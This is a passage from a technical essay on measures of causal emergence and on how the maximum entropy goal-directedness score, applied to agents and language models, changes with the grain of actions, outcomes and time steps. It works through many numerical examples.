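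In the modified chain the order does matter. If we group the states first, A leads to B with probability 1/12 at each step, so the probability of being in B after two steps is 1 − (11/12)² = 23/144, or about 16%. If we instead run the micro model for two steps, starting from states 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and then group, the probability is 1/12, or about 8%. Only state 3 leads to state 4, and no state leads to state 3, so a system still in A after the first step never leaves. The macro model treats A as an equal mixture of its three states at every step, although after the first step the only state in A that the system can occupy is state 1. After 20 steps, the macro model gives B a probability of 82%, but the true probability is still about 8%.

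Maximizing EI does not prevent this failure of consistency. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* also points out that the grouping with the highest EI may not be lumpable and may not be unique. Eberhardt and Lee trace both of their objections to the averaging and to a uniform distribution that comes from outside the system.

### Requiring the macro model to track the micro one

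The simplest repair is to allow only consistent groupings, as Hoel does in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. He also lists his first theory's reliance on EI, with its uniform interventions, as an outstanding problem. In the modified chain, the consistency requirement rules out grouping states 1, 2 and 3. The best remaining grouping combines only states 1 and 2, which are interchangeable, and has an EI of 0.71 bits. The gain over the micro description falls from 0.09 to 0.02 bits, so most of the original gain came from a macro model that makes false predictions.

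Exact consistency is hard for models estimated from data to meet. Liu and Zhang use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them, to define a version that allows for error. They define one rule for coarse-graining states and another for coarse-graining the dynamics. The rules are closed if together they give a consistent coarse-graining. The closure defect is the largest gap between the micro and macro predictions over the starting states the researcher considers. The researcher also decides how large a gap to accept.

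In the modified chain, the defect is 1/6 if we measure the gap by the probability of reaching B. It occurs at state 3, where the true probability is 1/4 and the macro model gives 1/12. A researcher who tolerates errors of up to 0.2 would accept the grouping, but that tolerance applies to one step, and after 20 steps the error is 0.74. An approximate test needs to cover the period over which someone will use the model.

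Some methods also require macro states to predict micro states to a set accuracy. According to Liu and Zhang, the original theory chose the partition with the highest EI without considering the closure defect, and later work on the Neural Information Squeezer and NIS+ corrected this by adding that requirement. The closure test checks whether the macro level can reproduce the coarse-grained dynamics, and the added requirement checks whether a macro state can stand in for the micro states it summarizes. Liu and Zhang hold that a usable coarse-graining needs to do well on both.

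The strictness of the second requirement depends on what the macro state has to predict. In the original four-state chain, a guess at the present micro state based on A is right only a third of the time. But A predicts the next micro state as well as the exact present micro state does, since both leave states 1, 2 and 3 equally likely.

These requirements address Eberhardt and Lee's objections much better than they address Aaronson's. The grouping into A and B in the original chain is consistent, but all of its 0.19-bit gain comes from the change of interventions. Liu and Zhang do not claim to remove this dependence. In their framework, a claim of emergence is always relative to a coarse-graining and to the property that is said to improve. They warn that unless researchers justify both choices independently, the claim may only mean that a preferred description does better on a preferred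 measure.

### Better explanations or new causal powers

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst accepts that a macro description can have a higher EI, but argues that EI can establish only epistemic emergence, in which a higher-level description lets us explain or predict better. It can't establish ontological emergence, in which something new exists at the higher level, such as a power to cause things that the parts lack.

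EI relies on the interventionist account of causation, developed by the philosopher James Woodward, in which causes are what we can manipulate to bring about their effects. One of Dewhurst's reasons is that he regards this as an account of how scientists use causal explanations, so a higher score on an interventionist measure doesn't imply a new power in the world.

Dewhurst's other reason would apply even if interventionism did describe causal powers. Every macro state consists of micro states, so every macro intervention is also a micro intervention. Nobody can set the four-state chain to A without setting it to state 1, 2 or 3. He argues that if grouping revealed additional causal power, the micro level would have to change correspondingly, since it has undergone the same intervention. The calculation for the four-state chain is consistent with his argument, because the micro description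 also carries 1 bit when the experimenter sets it in the same way.

Hoel does not claim that macro levels have powers independent of the micro level. He writes that nothing in the theory conflicts with physics, since the micro level fixes the macro level. But he resists treating the choice of description as merely a matter of convenience, because descriptions can be ranked by the strength of their causal relationships, and one ranks highest. Comolatti and Hoel answer the worry that EI captures only explanation by pointing to other measures that show gains. This helps answer the suspicion that the gains are peculiar to EI, but it helps less against Dewhurst, because those measures use the same transition probabilities, and Comolatti and Hoel themselves say that whether a gain means more causal work, information or explanation depends on the measure.

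Dewhurst's own proposal leaves more room for macro descriptions than his criticism suggests. He interprets causal emergence through what Dennett called real patterns, regularities that a higher-level description tracks better than a lower-level one. In the version he takes from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, a pattern is real if it supports predictions, records some structure more efficiently than a complete list of the details, and is needed to track some aspect of that structure. Which descriptions are more efficient is an objective matter, so a pattern can be real without adding any causal power. On this reading, EI is a formal method for finding such patterns.

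The four-state chain has a pattern of this kind. Suppose it starts in state 1 and runs for 100 steps. An exact record of its path takes about 158 bits, because each step goes to one of three equally likely states. At the macro level, one bit records that the system is in A, and that is enough to predict whether it will ever reach state 4.

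## Spreading causal contributions over many scales

The 2013 theory gives a causal role only to the scale where EI peaks. Hoel objects to his own earlier theory because a computer has circuitry, machine code and an operating system, and it is hard to believe that only one of these has a causal role. His revision, Causal Emergence 2.0, credits each scale with the causal contribution it adds beyond the finer scales, and replaces EI with a score built from what he calls causal primitives (CP).

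### Sufficiency, necessity and CP

The primitives are sufficiency and necessity, which Comolatti and Hoel found to underlie most measures of causation. The revised theory averages each primitive over all of a description's transitions, weighting each transition by how often it occurs when all starting states are equally likely. CP is the sum of the two averages minus 1, and ranges from 0 to 1.

In the four-state chain, state 1 has sufficiency 1/3 and necessity 1 − 2/9 = 7/9 for each of its three possible successors. States 2 and 3 have the same values, and state 4 has 1 for both. Average sufficiency is 0.5 and average necessity is 0.83, so CP is 0.5 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.33. When the states are grouped into A and B, CP is 1.

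CP also has an information-theoretic version, determinism plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.41 for the four-state chain. Hoel adds noise and shared effects to simulated systems and finds that the two versions rise and fall together. The CP figures below use the information-theoretic version, which equals the effectiveness of the 2013 theory, so the revised score is EI divided by log₂ n.

### A path from micro to macro

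A path starts at the micro description and merges states step by step, so each description is a coarse-graining of the one before. The gain at each step is the CP of the new description minus the CP of the previous one, and causal emergence is now the total gain. In the four-state chain, one path merges states 1 and 2, then adds state 3 to the same group.

| Description | EI (bits) | log₂ n | CP | Gain |
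|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0.81 | 2 | 0.41 | |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| {1,2,3}, {4} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

The total gain is 0.59. It could not have been larger, because CP cannot exceed 1.

Hoel first finds the path's endpoint, which is the consistent description with the highest CP. If several tie, he takes the one with the most states. He then takes the longest path of consistent descriptions to that endpoint. The four-state chain has three such paths, depending on which two of states 1, 2 and 3 merge first, and all three give the same figures.

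His main illustration has eight states. Four of them each have their own single successor, and the other four share one row of the transition matrix. CP starts at 0.66 and reaches 1 when the four identical states are merged. Further merging leaves it at 1, so the coarser descriptions contribute nothing. Under the 2013 theory, only the five-state description would have received credit. Under the revised theory, the micro level contributes 0.66 and the merged descriptions together contribute the remaining third.

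### The shrinking divisor

Writing out the definitions of determinism and specificity shows what CP measures:

CP = (1 − H(next | present) / log₂ n) + H(next) / log₂ n − 1 = (H(next) − H(next | present)) / log₂ n

Here H(next) is the entropy of the next state, and H(next | present) is the entropy that remains when the present state is known. Their difference is the mutual information between the two states, so CP is that information as a fraction of the maximum possible with n states. CP can rise because the information rises or because log₂ n falls. In the four-state chain, grouping states into A and B multiplies EI by 1.23 and halves log₂ n, so most of the rise in CP comes from the smaller divisor.

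In the dispute over interventions, Hoel correctly points out that the revised theory can find emergence without uniform probabilities at each scale. If the four micro states each have probability 1/4, and A and B get the 3/4 and 1/4 that follow from this, as Aaronson wanted, CP still rises from 0.41 to 0.81. But the information is 0.81 bits at both levels. When the macro probabilities follow from the micro ones, the data-processing inequality prevents any rise in information, so the whole gain in this version of CP must come from the divisor. The argument then depends on whether dividing by the size of a description is a fair way to compare descriptions.

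The version with sufficiency and necessity has no explicit divisor, but coarse-graining helps it in a related way. State 1 has only a 1/3 chance of leading to any particular state, but it is certain to lead to A. Merging states makes the effect less specific and therefore easier to bring about.

### Two blocks of four states

Hoel argues that EI misses real cases of causal emergence. In his example, eight states form two blocks of four, and from any state the system is equally likely to move to each of the four states in the same block. EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two blocks, and CP rises from 1/3 to 1 only because its divisor, log₂ n, falls from 3 to 1. Over 50 small steps, Hoel then makes the system more likely to stay in its current state, until it never leaves. The gain in CP from grouping the states shrinks gradually to zero, while EI is never higher for the blocks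 than for the states.

A defender of CP can reply that, in the eight-state description, setting the system to one state of a block instead of another makes no difference to what happens next, and that a measure of causation should reflect this. Computational mechanics, a theory that groups a process's possible histories when they predict the same future, has a related ratio. Liu and Zhang describe its predictive efficiency as the information a state carries about the future, divided by the entropy of the state. If the four micro states of the original chain are equally probable, this ratio is 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41. Grouping them into A and B raises it to 0.81/0.81 = 1, because the information stays the same while the memory an observer needs falls from 2 bits to 0.81. This is a real improvement, and it doesn't depend on any special choice of macro interventions.

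The critic's case is strongest partway through the 50 steps. Suppose each state stays put with probability 5/8 and moves to each other state in its block with probability 1/8. The eight-state description then has an EI of 1.45 bits and the two blocks have 1 bit. Grouping the states discards almost a third of the information but raises CP from 0.48 to 1. Once every state leads only to itself, the eight-state description has an EI of 3 bits and the two blocks still have 1 bit. Both then have a CP of 1, although anyone who wanted to control the system would prefer the eight states.

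Hoel's rule for ties also prefers them, and he allows researchers who want a single scale for modelling to restore the size factor, which turns CP back into EI. CP measures how cleanly a description's causes map onto its effects, and EI also counts how many causes and effects the description distinguishes. Both results for the two-block system are correct, but a gain in CP alone does not show that the coarser model gives an experimenter more information.

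### Emergent complexity

Hoel suspects that a large enough system may always have some macro description with a CP near 1. If so, a high CP at the top of a path would be little help in characterizing a particular system, and it would be more interesting to know how the gains are distributed along the path. He measures this with emergent complexity. Each step's share is its gain divided by the total gain, and emergent complexity is the entropy of these shares. It is zero if one step supplies the whole gain and log₂ L if L steps contribute equally. In the four-state chain the shares are 0.29 and 0.71, which gives 0.87 bits out of a possible 1.

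He compares two eight-state systems, each of which ends as two macro states of four states each. In the first, which he calls top-heavy, the states inside each macro state are interchangeable, and the largest gain, 0.18, comes at the final merge. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the other three, so the gains peak earlier. The top-heavy system has an emergent complexity of 1.67 bits, and the second has 2.07 bits. Going from eight states to two takes six merges, so the maximum is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

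The top-heavy system's CP rises from 0.14 at eight states to 0.41 at two. Multiplying by the divisors, log₂ 8 = 3 and log₂ 2 = 1, gives an EI of about 0.41 bits at both scales, so the entire gain again comes from the divisor. The divisor also helps produce the top-heavy shape. Going from eight states to seven cuts log₂ n by 6%, but going from three to two cuts it by 37%, so merging interchangeable states tends to put the largest gain last. Even a system with no intermediate structure scores 1.67 out of 2.58. The 0.40-bit difference between the two systems' scores is better evidence of intermediate structure than either score alone.

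The order of merging matters too. In the two-block example, a path that alternates merges between the two blocks raises CP at all six steps. If the path merges all of one block first, CP falls from 0.36 to 0.31 at the third step. The entropy formula does not work on this second path because the fall makes one of the shares negative. The longest-path rule cannot choose between the two paths because they are equally long.

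### Many paths at once

*Engineering Emergence* removes the need to choose a path. Jansma and Hoel compare each partition with every finer partition that could be merged into it, and credit it with its gain over the best of them. They drop partitions that gain nothing and call the remaining ones the emergent hierarchy.

Five of the four-state chain's 15 partitions remain. The micro description keeps its CP of 0.41, each of the three ways of merging two interchangeable states adds 0.17, and the grouping into A and B adds 0.42. These contributions sum to 1.35, more than the maximum CP of 1, because the same gain is counted in full for each of the three merges. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions need not sum to 1, and suggest that a future version could use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players.

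One five-state system has a state that it can leave but never enter, two states that it cycles between, and two that it ends up in. A search of all 52 partitions of this system found five that made a positive causal contribution. The largest contribution came from the partition that groups the states by these three roles.

When there are many paths, emergent complexity has two parts: the entropy of the gains along a path, averaged over all paths, and how unevenly the gains fall among partitions with the same number of states. Jansma and Hoel tested both on networks of 40 states, grown by attaching each new state to an existing one. A parameter, α, sets how strongly new states prefer well-connected ones, and α = 1 produces scale-free networks, in which a few states have a very large number of connections. The gains clustered near the micro level when α was below 1 and near the top when it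 was well above 1. The product of the two measures peaked around α = 1. Forty states have far too many partitions to list, so they used an algorithm that follows a sample of promising merges.

They also designed systems in which exactly one macro description makes a causal contribution. Their building block is a ring of states in which the system stays put with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state with probability 0.8. Merging part of a ring simplifies little, but merging all of it leaves a single state that always leads to itself. In seven-state systems built this way, only one of the 877 partitions adds any causal contribution to that of the micro level.

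*Engineering Emergence* keeps inconsistent descriptions, which Hoel's single-path version discards. Jansma and Hoel report that checking for consistency did not significantly change their results, but they do not show the data. It does make a difference in the modified four-state chain, where state 3 leads to state 4 a quarter of the time. Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 gives a CP of 0.79, while the best consistent grouping has 0.45. The method would therefore give substantial credit to a macro model whose predictions are badly wrong after 20 steps.

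### Other measures of emergence

Several other research groups measure emergence without EI or CP. Liu and Zhang warn that the criteria can rank the same system differently.

Rosas and colleagues ask whether a macro process contains all the causes of its own future. They find the smallest set of distinctions among past micro states that changes the probabilities of future macro states. If the macro process already records all of those distinctions, it is causally closed, and an experimenter who controls it gains nothing by also controlling the micro details. They prove that a macro process is causally closed exactly when knowing the micro states does not improve forecasts of it. A level is either closed or not, and a system can have several closed levels, one inside another. In one of their examples, a walker moves at random through a network made of communities, with strong links inside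 each community and weak links between them. The walker's exact node, its current community and the size of that community form three nested levels, and each coarser level can be forecast from its own past just as well without the detail below it.

A level can be closed without any gain in CP. Rosas and colleagues analyse a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell and its two neighbours. On a ring of five cells, the parity of the number of 1s (odd or even) never changes, so parity is a closed macro variable that carries one of the system's five bits. But each of the 32 micro patterns leads to a different next pattern, so CP is 1 at the micro level and no coarse-graining can increase it. Hoel uses cases of this sort to argue that closure identifies valid summaries but doesn't measure what they add. Closure may still be enough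 for someone who wants to know which levels can be studied on their own.

Information decomposition compares a whole with its parts. Its measure, Ψ, is the information a macro variable carries about its own future, minus the sum of what each part alone carries about that future. Yuan and colleagues note that a positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence but not necessary. The analyst also has to supply the macro variable. Suppose the four states of the original chain are the settings of two switches, with both on in state 4. The grouping into A and B then carries 0.81 bits about its own future and each switch alone carries 0.31 bits about that future, so Ψ is 0.19 bits. This matches the gain in EI only by coincidence.

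When parts share information, the subtraction counts it more than once, so Ψ can be negative in a system whose parts behave alike. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct this by adding the repeated information back in stages, starting with what all the parts have in common. For the two switches, this raises Ψ to 0.50 bits. They also simulated flocks of ten "boids", simple agents that steer by their neighbours, with the flock's centre of mass as the macro variable. When the boids did not avoid each other, they circled in a rigid formation, and Ψ averaged −1.39. The first correction raised it to 0.66. With every correction applied, the rigid flock scored higher than the looser flocks that had scored highest before. In recordings of six groups of ten sweetfish, the first correction raised the average from −0.01 to 0.98.

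These results depend on how one defines shared information. Sas and colleagues define it as the smallest amount that any single part carries, which is the most that all the parts could have in common under the usual requirements for such a definition. This makes their first correction as large as possible, and another definition might change the fish results much less. Hoel objects more generally that mutual information depends on how varied the data are. In a ring of gates that copy one another, every gate fully determines the next, but the mutual information is zero if the ring always starts in the same state. Sas and colleagues agree that their measures capture statistical dependence and not causal mechanism.

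Dynamical reversibility, the basis of the singular-value score, describes how close a transition matrix comes to giving each state a single successor that no other state shares. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* distinguishes this from the reversibility of a process that looks the same forwards and backwards, which concerns long-run probabilities instead of individual states. The score needs no search through partitions, but it needs a threshold below which singular values count as negligible. In the two-block example, the gain starts at 0.75. As soon as the states become slightly more likely to stay put, every singular value is above zero, so with a very small threshold none is negligible and the gain drops to zero.

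Hoel adapts the method by leaving out the largest singular value, which is at least 1 in every Markov chain, and comparing the largest of the remaining values with their average. For the four-state chain the remaining values are 1, 0 and 0, and the difference is 2/3, which equals the gain in CP he computes from sufficiency and necessity. He also applies the method to the two systems from his comparison of emergent complexity. The top-heavy system has one singular value above the average, which fits a system with no intermediate structure better than a score of 1.67 bits does. The other system has three values above the average.

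## How a goal-directedness score changes with the grain of actions and outcomes

Effective information can rise under coarse-graining because its baseline, a uniform distribution over states, changes with the number of states. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) also has a uniform baseline, but over the actions available to an agent. Merging some of those actions changes the baseline, so an agent's score can change even if its behaviour stays the same. Grouping outcomes or time steps can also change the score, for different reasons.

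### How MEG scores a policy

MacDermott and colleagues start from a causal model that contains an agent's decisions and the outcomes those decisions affect. The observer proposes a utility function, which scores how good each outcome would be for the agent. For the mouse with cheese on its left or its right, the function could give 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The observer then predicts how an agent with this utility function would behave. A clumsy mouse may want the cheese as much as one that always gets it, so the method allows for every level of success. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, it takes the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything beyond that level of success. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected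 utility and β is a "rationality parameter". If β is 0, the choice is uniformly random. A large positive β makes the policy nearly always pick the best action, and a negative β makes it favour the worst.

From this family, the observer selects the policy that best predicts what the agent actually does, and compares it with a random guess:

MEG = max over π* of the average of Σ [ln π*(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

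Here π* is a policy from the family, d is the action the agent takes, s is the situation it acts in, and n is the number of actions available. The sum is over all the agent's decisions, and the average is over its actual behaviour. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the prediction is perfect, and MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

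MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision. A uniformly random policy scores 0, as does any agent that cannot affect the utility. An agent reaches the maximum if its policy is the only best one or the only worst one for the utility function, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. They suggest that anyone who finds this odd could put a minus sign on the score of a policy that does worse than random.

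Adding a constant to the utility function or multiplying it by any nonzero number doesn't change the score, because the most random policies stay the same. If β were fixed at 1 instead, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse and its goal were the same.

The score depends on the situations an agent meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different places. To calculate MEG, an observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so recorded behaviour is not enough. The calculation may also be intractable for large problems.

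MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the evidence a set of variables provides that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. A low score may therefore mean only that the observer measured the wrong variables. They do not calculate how much the score differs between a binary variable and a fine-grained one.

### Four arms or two options

The effect is easy to calculate in an example that is not one of theirs, a maze with four arms. The cheese is always in the north arm, and a mouse goes north 80% of the time. The utility function is 1 for north and 0 for the other three arms.

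With four possible actions, the best-fitting policy gives north a probability of 0.8 and each other arm 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.067 ≈ −0.72, and uniform guessing gives ln(1/4) ≈ −1.39, so MEG is 0.67 nats. The way the mouse divides its other visits among the three remaining arms doesn't affect MEG, because the utility function gives those arms the same utility.

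An observer could instead record only whether the mouse goes north or elsewhere. There are now two actions, and the calculation is the same as for the mouse with cheese on its left or right, so MEG falls to 0.19.

| Share of visits to the north arm | Four actions | North or elsewhere | North or elsewhere, chance set at 1/4 and 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
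| 50% | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 25% (random choice of arm) | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

A mouse that picks an arm at random scores 0 with four actions but 0.13 with two, because the two-action description treats going north half of the time as chance and this mouse goes north only a quarter of the time. A mouse that goes north half of the time, twice as often as the random one, scores 0 with two actions. Coarse-graining has therefore reversed the order of the two mice, which a change of units could not do. With the optional minus sign, the random mouse would score −0.13, as if it were avoiding the cheese.

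The last column removes the problem by deriving the chance baseline from the fine level. A random choice among four arms leads north with probability 1/4 and elsewhere with probability 3/4, so the observer uses these probabilities instead of 1/2 and 1/2. The score becomes 0.8 ln(0.8/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.75) ≈ 0.67 for the 80% mouse and 0 for the random mouse. Aaronson wanted this adjustment for effective information.

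The match is exact here because the utility function gives the merged arms the same value. If the observer allows any utility function over the four arms, merging can lose evidence. Suppose the mouse goes east whenever it doesn't go north. A utility function that ranks north first, east second and the other two much lower gives a score of about 0.89 with four actions. Merging east, south and west hides the preference for east, and the score with the carried-up baseline is 0.67. With this baseline, merging actions can't raise the score.

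### Which actions count as different

Carrying the baseline up makes two grains comparable, but someone still has to choose the finest list of actions. Suppose the observer lists 13 actions, made up of ten ways of walking into the north arm and one way of walking into each of the other three arms. A random choice from this list leads north 77% of the time, so the mouse that goes north 80% of the time scores only 0.003 nats.

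The score changes only if the finer description divides some options into more actions than others. If the mouse can twitch its left or its right whisker on the way into any arm, there are eight actions, two for each arm, and the score is still 0.67. Logicians distinguish these cases for the principle of maximum entropy in general, under which a reasoner adopts the most random probabilities that fit the evidence. According to *Measure Selection* (2013), the principle is language independent, so adding unrelated vocabulary changes nothing, but it is not representation independent, so describing the same facts differently can change the answer.

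In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller show that the probabilities given by maximum entropy can depend on the reasoner's vocabulary. If a reasoner knows nothing about an object and has only the word "colourful", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If the reasoner instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", any combination of which may apply, and "colourful" means that at least one of them does, the probability is 7/8. They prove that a method that completely avoids this dependence, and also ignores irrelevant information, can conclude almost nothing beyond what follows logically from the evidence.

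Their own, more modest proposal uses relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and keeps the answer the same only under a chosen class of redescriptions. Carrying the chance baseline up to the coarser scale is a similar fix, and it also requires choosing a starting point.

A natural starting point is to count two actions as different only if they have different effects. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) propose this in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, a setting where designers often reward varied behaviour to encourage exploration. If two of three actions lead to the same next state, an agent that picks actions uniformly at random enters that state two thirds of the time. Baram and colleagues instead reward variety in the next state. In a deterministic environment, this is equivalent to merging the redundant actions.

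In the maze, this rule would merge the ten ways into the north arm and restore the score to 0.67. But it works only if the observer ignores differences between the paw prints left by the ten routes. If the prints count as part of the next state, the 13 actions have 13 different effects. With this rule, the observer must choose the grain of states instead of the grain of actions.

### Other scores with a chance baseline

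Other measures have this difficulty too. The blog post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes one by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of possible outcomes, then converts the fraction into bits. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits. Reaching the cheese scores 2 bits if the outcomes are the four arms, but 1 bit if they are only "north" and "elsewhere".

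The post also gives a version that replaces the count with the default probability of doing at least as well. That probability is 1/4 on either description, so the score is 2 bits on both. A commenter objects that finding the right default is the entire problem, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize measures such as MEG for mixing goal-directedness with ability. Their score is the agent's gain over a uniformly random policy divided by the gain it would make if it used its abilities fully. If the mouse could get the cheese every time but does so 80% of the time, it scores (0.8 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.73 with four actions and 0.6 with two. The random mouse scores 0 with four actions and −0.5 with two. If 80% is the best the mouse can do, it scores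 1 on both descriptions, so the grain of actions affects the score only for agents that fall short of their abilities.

Tests by Everitt and colleagues show how such a choice arises in practice. In one, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The random baseline stacks two blocks chosen at random. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair gives a 15 cm tower on average, and the tallest pair gives 17 cm. A model that could always find the tallest two, but whose towers average 16 cm, would score 0.5. A baseline agent that issued random commands might never complete a tower, and if its towers counted as 0 cm, the same model would score 0.94.

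A score without a chance baseline avoids the problem, but it ignores how many options the agent had. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares, and measured the share of its moves that were optimal. By that measure, the 80% mouse scores 80% on either description of the maze, even though picking the best of four options 80% of the time is more impressive than picking the best of two.

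The randomness of a policy also depends on the grain at which it is measured. Arghal and colleagues found that once a language model has written out its reasoning, the probability of the move it then chooses is close to 1, so the model looks deterministic. They therefore estimated its policy from how often it made each move over repeated runs on the same grid, where its choices varied.

### Finer and coarser outcomes

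If the agent's goal is unknown, the observer chooses an outcome variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues then define MEG as the highest score over all utility functions that depend on this variable.

If the actions stay the same, making the outcome variable finer can raise this score but never lower it. Any utility function over coarse outcomes is also a utility function over fine ones, with the same value for every fine outcome in a group. Refinement therefore adds candidate utility functions without removing any, so the maximum score over them can't fall.

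Suppose the cheese is in the north arm of the four-arm maze and the mouse always goes east. If the outcome is "cheese" or "no cheese", the best explanation is that the mouse avoids the cheese. This rules out north but leaves the other three arms equally likely, so MEG is ln 4 − ln 3 ≈ 0.29 nats. If the outcome is the arm where the mouse ends up, a utility function that favours east predicts every move, and MEG rises to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats.

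Arghal and colleagues built grids with two equally short paths to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If the only recorded outcome is whether the model reaches the goal, its choice of path is no evidence of any aim. If the record also includes whether it picked up the key, and we treat the choice of path as a single decision with two options, MEG is about 0.06 nats, which reflects a small attraction to the key.

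Refining the outcome variable far enough makes the score useless. If the variable includes both the situation and the action taken in it, some utility function rewards exactly what the agent does, so every deterministic policy reaches the maximum. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for any goal concerning cheese and 0.69 for the goal of turning left. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful.

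They avoid this result by letting the observer leave the agent's actions out of the outcome variable, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. Leaving out the actions is not always enough, because a sufficiently detailed description of their consequences usually reveals them. In the maze, for example, the arm where the mouse ends up is an outcome, but it completely reveals the action.

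It can also be unclear what the finer goal would be. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and they see no general way to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it.

Another approach derives the grouping of outcomes from the goal. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025), a goal is a ranking of possible experiences, and experiences that rank equally count as a single state. All routes to the park are equivalent for someone who only wants to get there, but if they also want coffee, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't.

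A group of outcomes can also be too coarse for a limited agent to use. In a simulation from *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024), an agent takes 30 random steps along a line, and its goal is to end up in one region and not in another. It can change its usual policy only by a limited amount, measured in bits. When the desired region moves further away, no policy within that limit makes the agent noticeably more likely to reach it. The algorithm then adds an intermediate target that the agent can reach, and from there it can reach the original one.

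This method is useful for designing an agent whose goal is known, because the goal determines the grain. It is less useful for measuring goal-directedness, because the observer needs a description of the outcomes before knowing the goal.

### A wider goal in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up. It receives 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

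One experiment tested policies that act at random some of the time and optimally otherwise. For the environment's own reward function, MEG was 2.4 nats when 10% of moves were random, 0.2 at 50% and almost 0 from 70% upwards. For the best utility function found using a small neural network, the corresponding figures were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.1.

The other experiment widened the goal from one square to as many as four, so that more final positions counted as the same success, and scored an optimal policy for each width.

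| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward roughly halves, although it rises slightly at the last step. Their explanation is that more policies do well when the goal is wide, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score in the last column hardly changes. A map of where the agent spends its time shows that it still heads for the nearest squares when the goal covers four. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does.

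With a goal of one square, the utility function found by the search scored lower than the true reward, although the best utility function should score at least as high. Training the neural network can miss the best function, so the method gives only a lower bound. The comparison between goal widths also doesn't isolate the effect of grain, because each width has its own optimal policy. It does show that an agent can look half as goal-directed when the observer describes its goal too broadly, even if its designers used that broad description.

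The gap between 37.8 for an optimal policy and 2.4 for one with 10% random moves is surprisingly large. A likely reason is that maximum-entropy policies make serious mistakes much less often than harmless ones, while an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. A single value of β cannot fit both how often this agent moves correctly and how often it steps off the cliff.

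### Merging time steps

MEG adds up over decisions, so it depends on how many decisions the observer counts. Suppose the north arm of the maze is ten squares long, and the mouse has exactly ten moves in which to reach the cheese at the end. Always going north scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats if the observer counts it as a single choice among four arms, and 10 ln 4 ≈ 13.9 nats if the observer counts ten moves with four directions each. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as natural, because a longer problem offers more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. However, it means that scores at different time grains are not directly comparable.

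Dividing each score by its maximum would make both walks score 1, but the result would still change when actions are merged. For the mouse that goes north 80% of the time, it is 0.67/1.39 ≈ 0.48 with four actions and 0.19/0.69 ≈ 0.28 with two.

Merging time steps doesn't always change the chance baseline. If a mouse moves left or right twice, the observer can treat the two moves as one choice among four plans: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. Two random moves produce each plan with probability 1/4, the same as choosing uniformly among the four plans.

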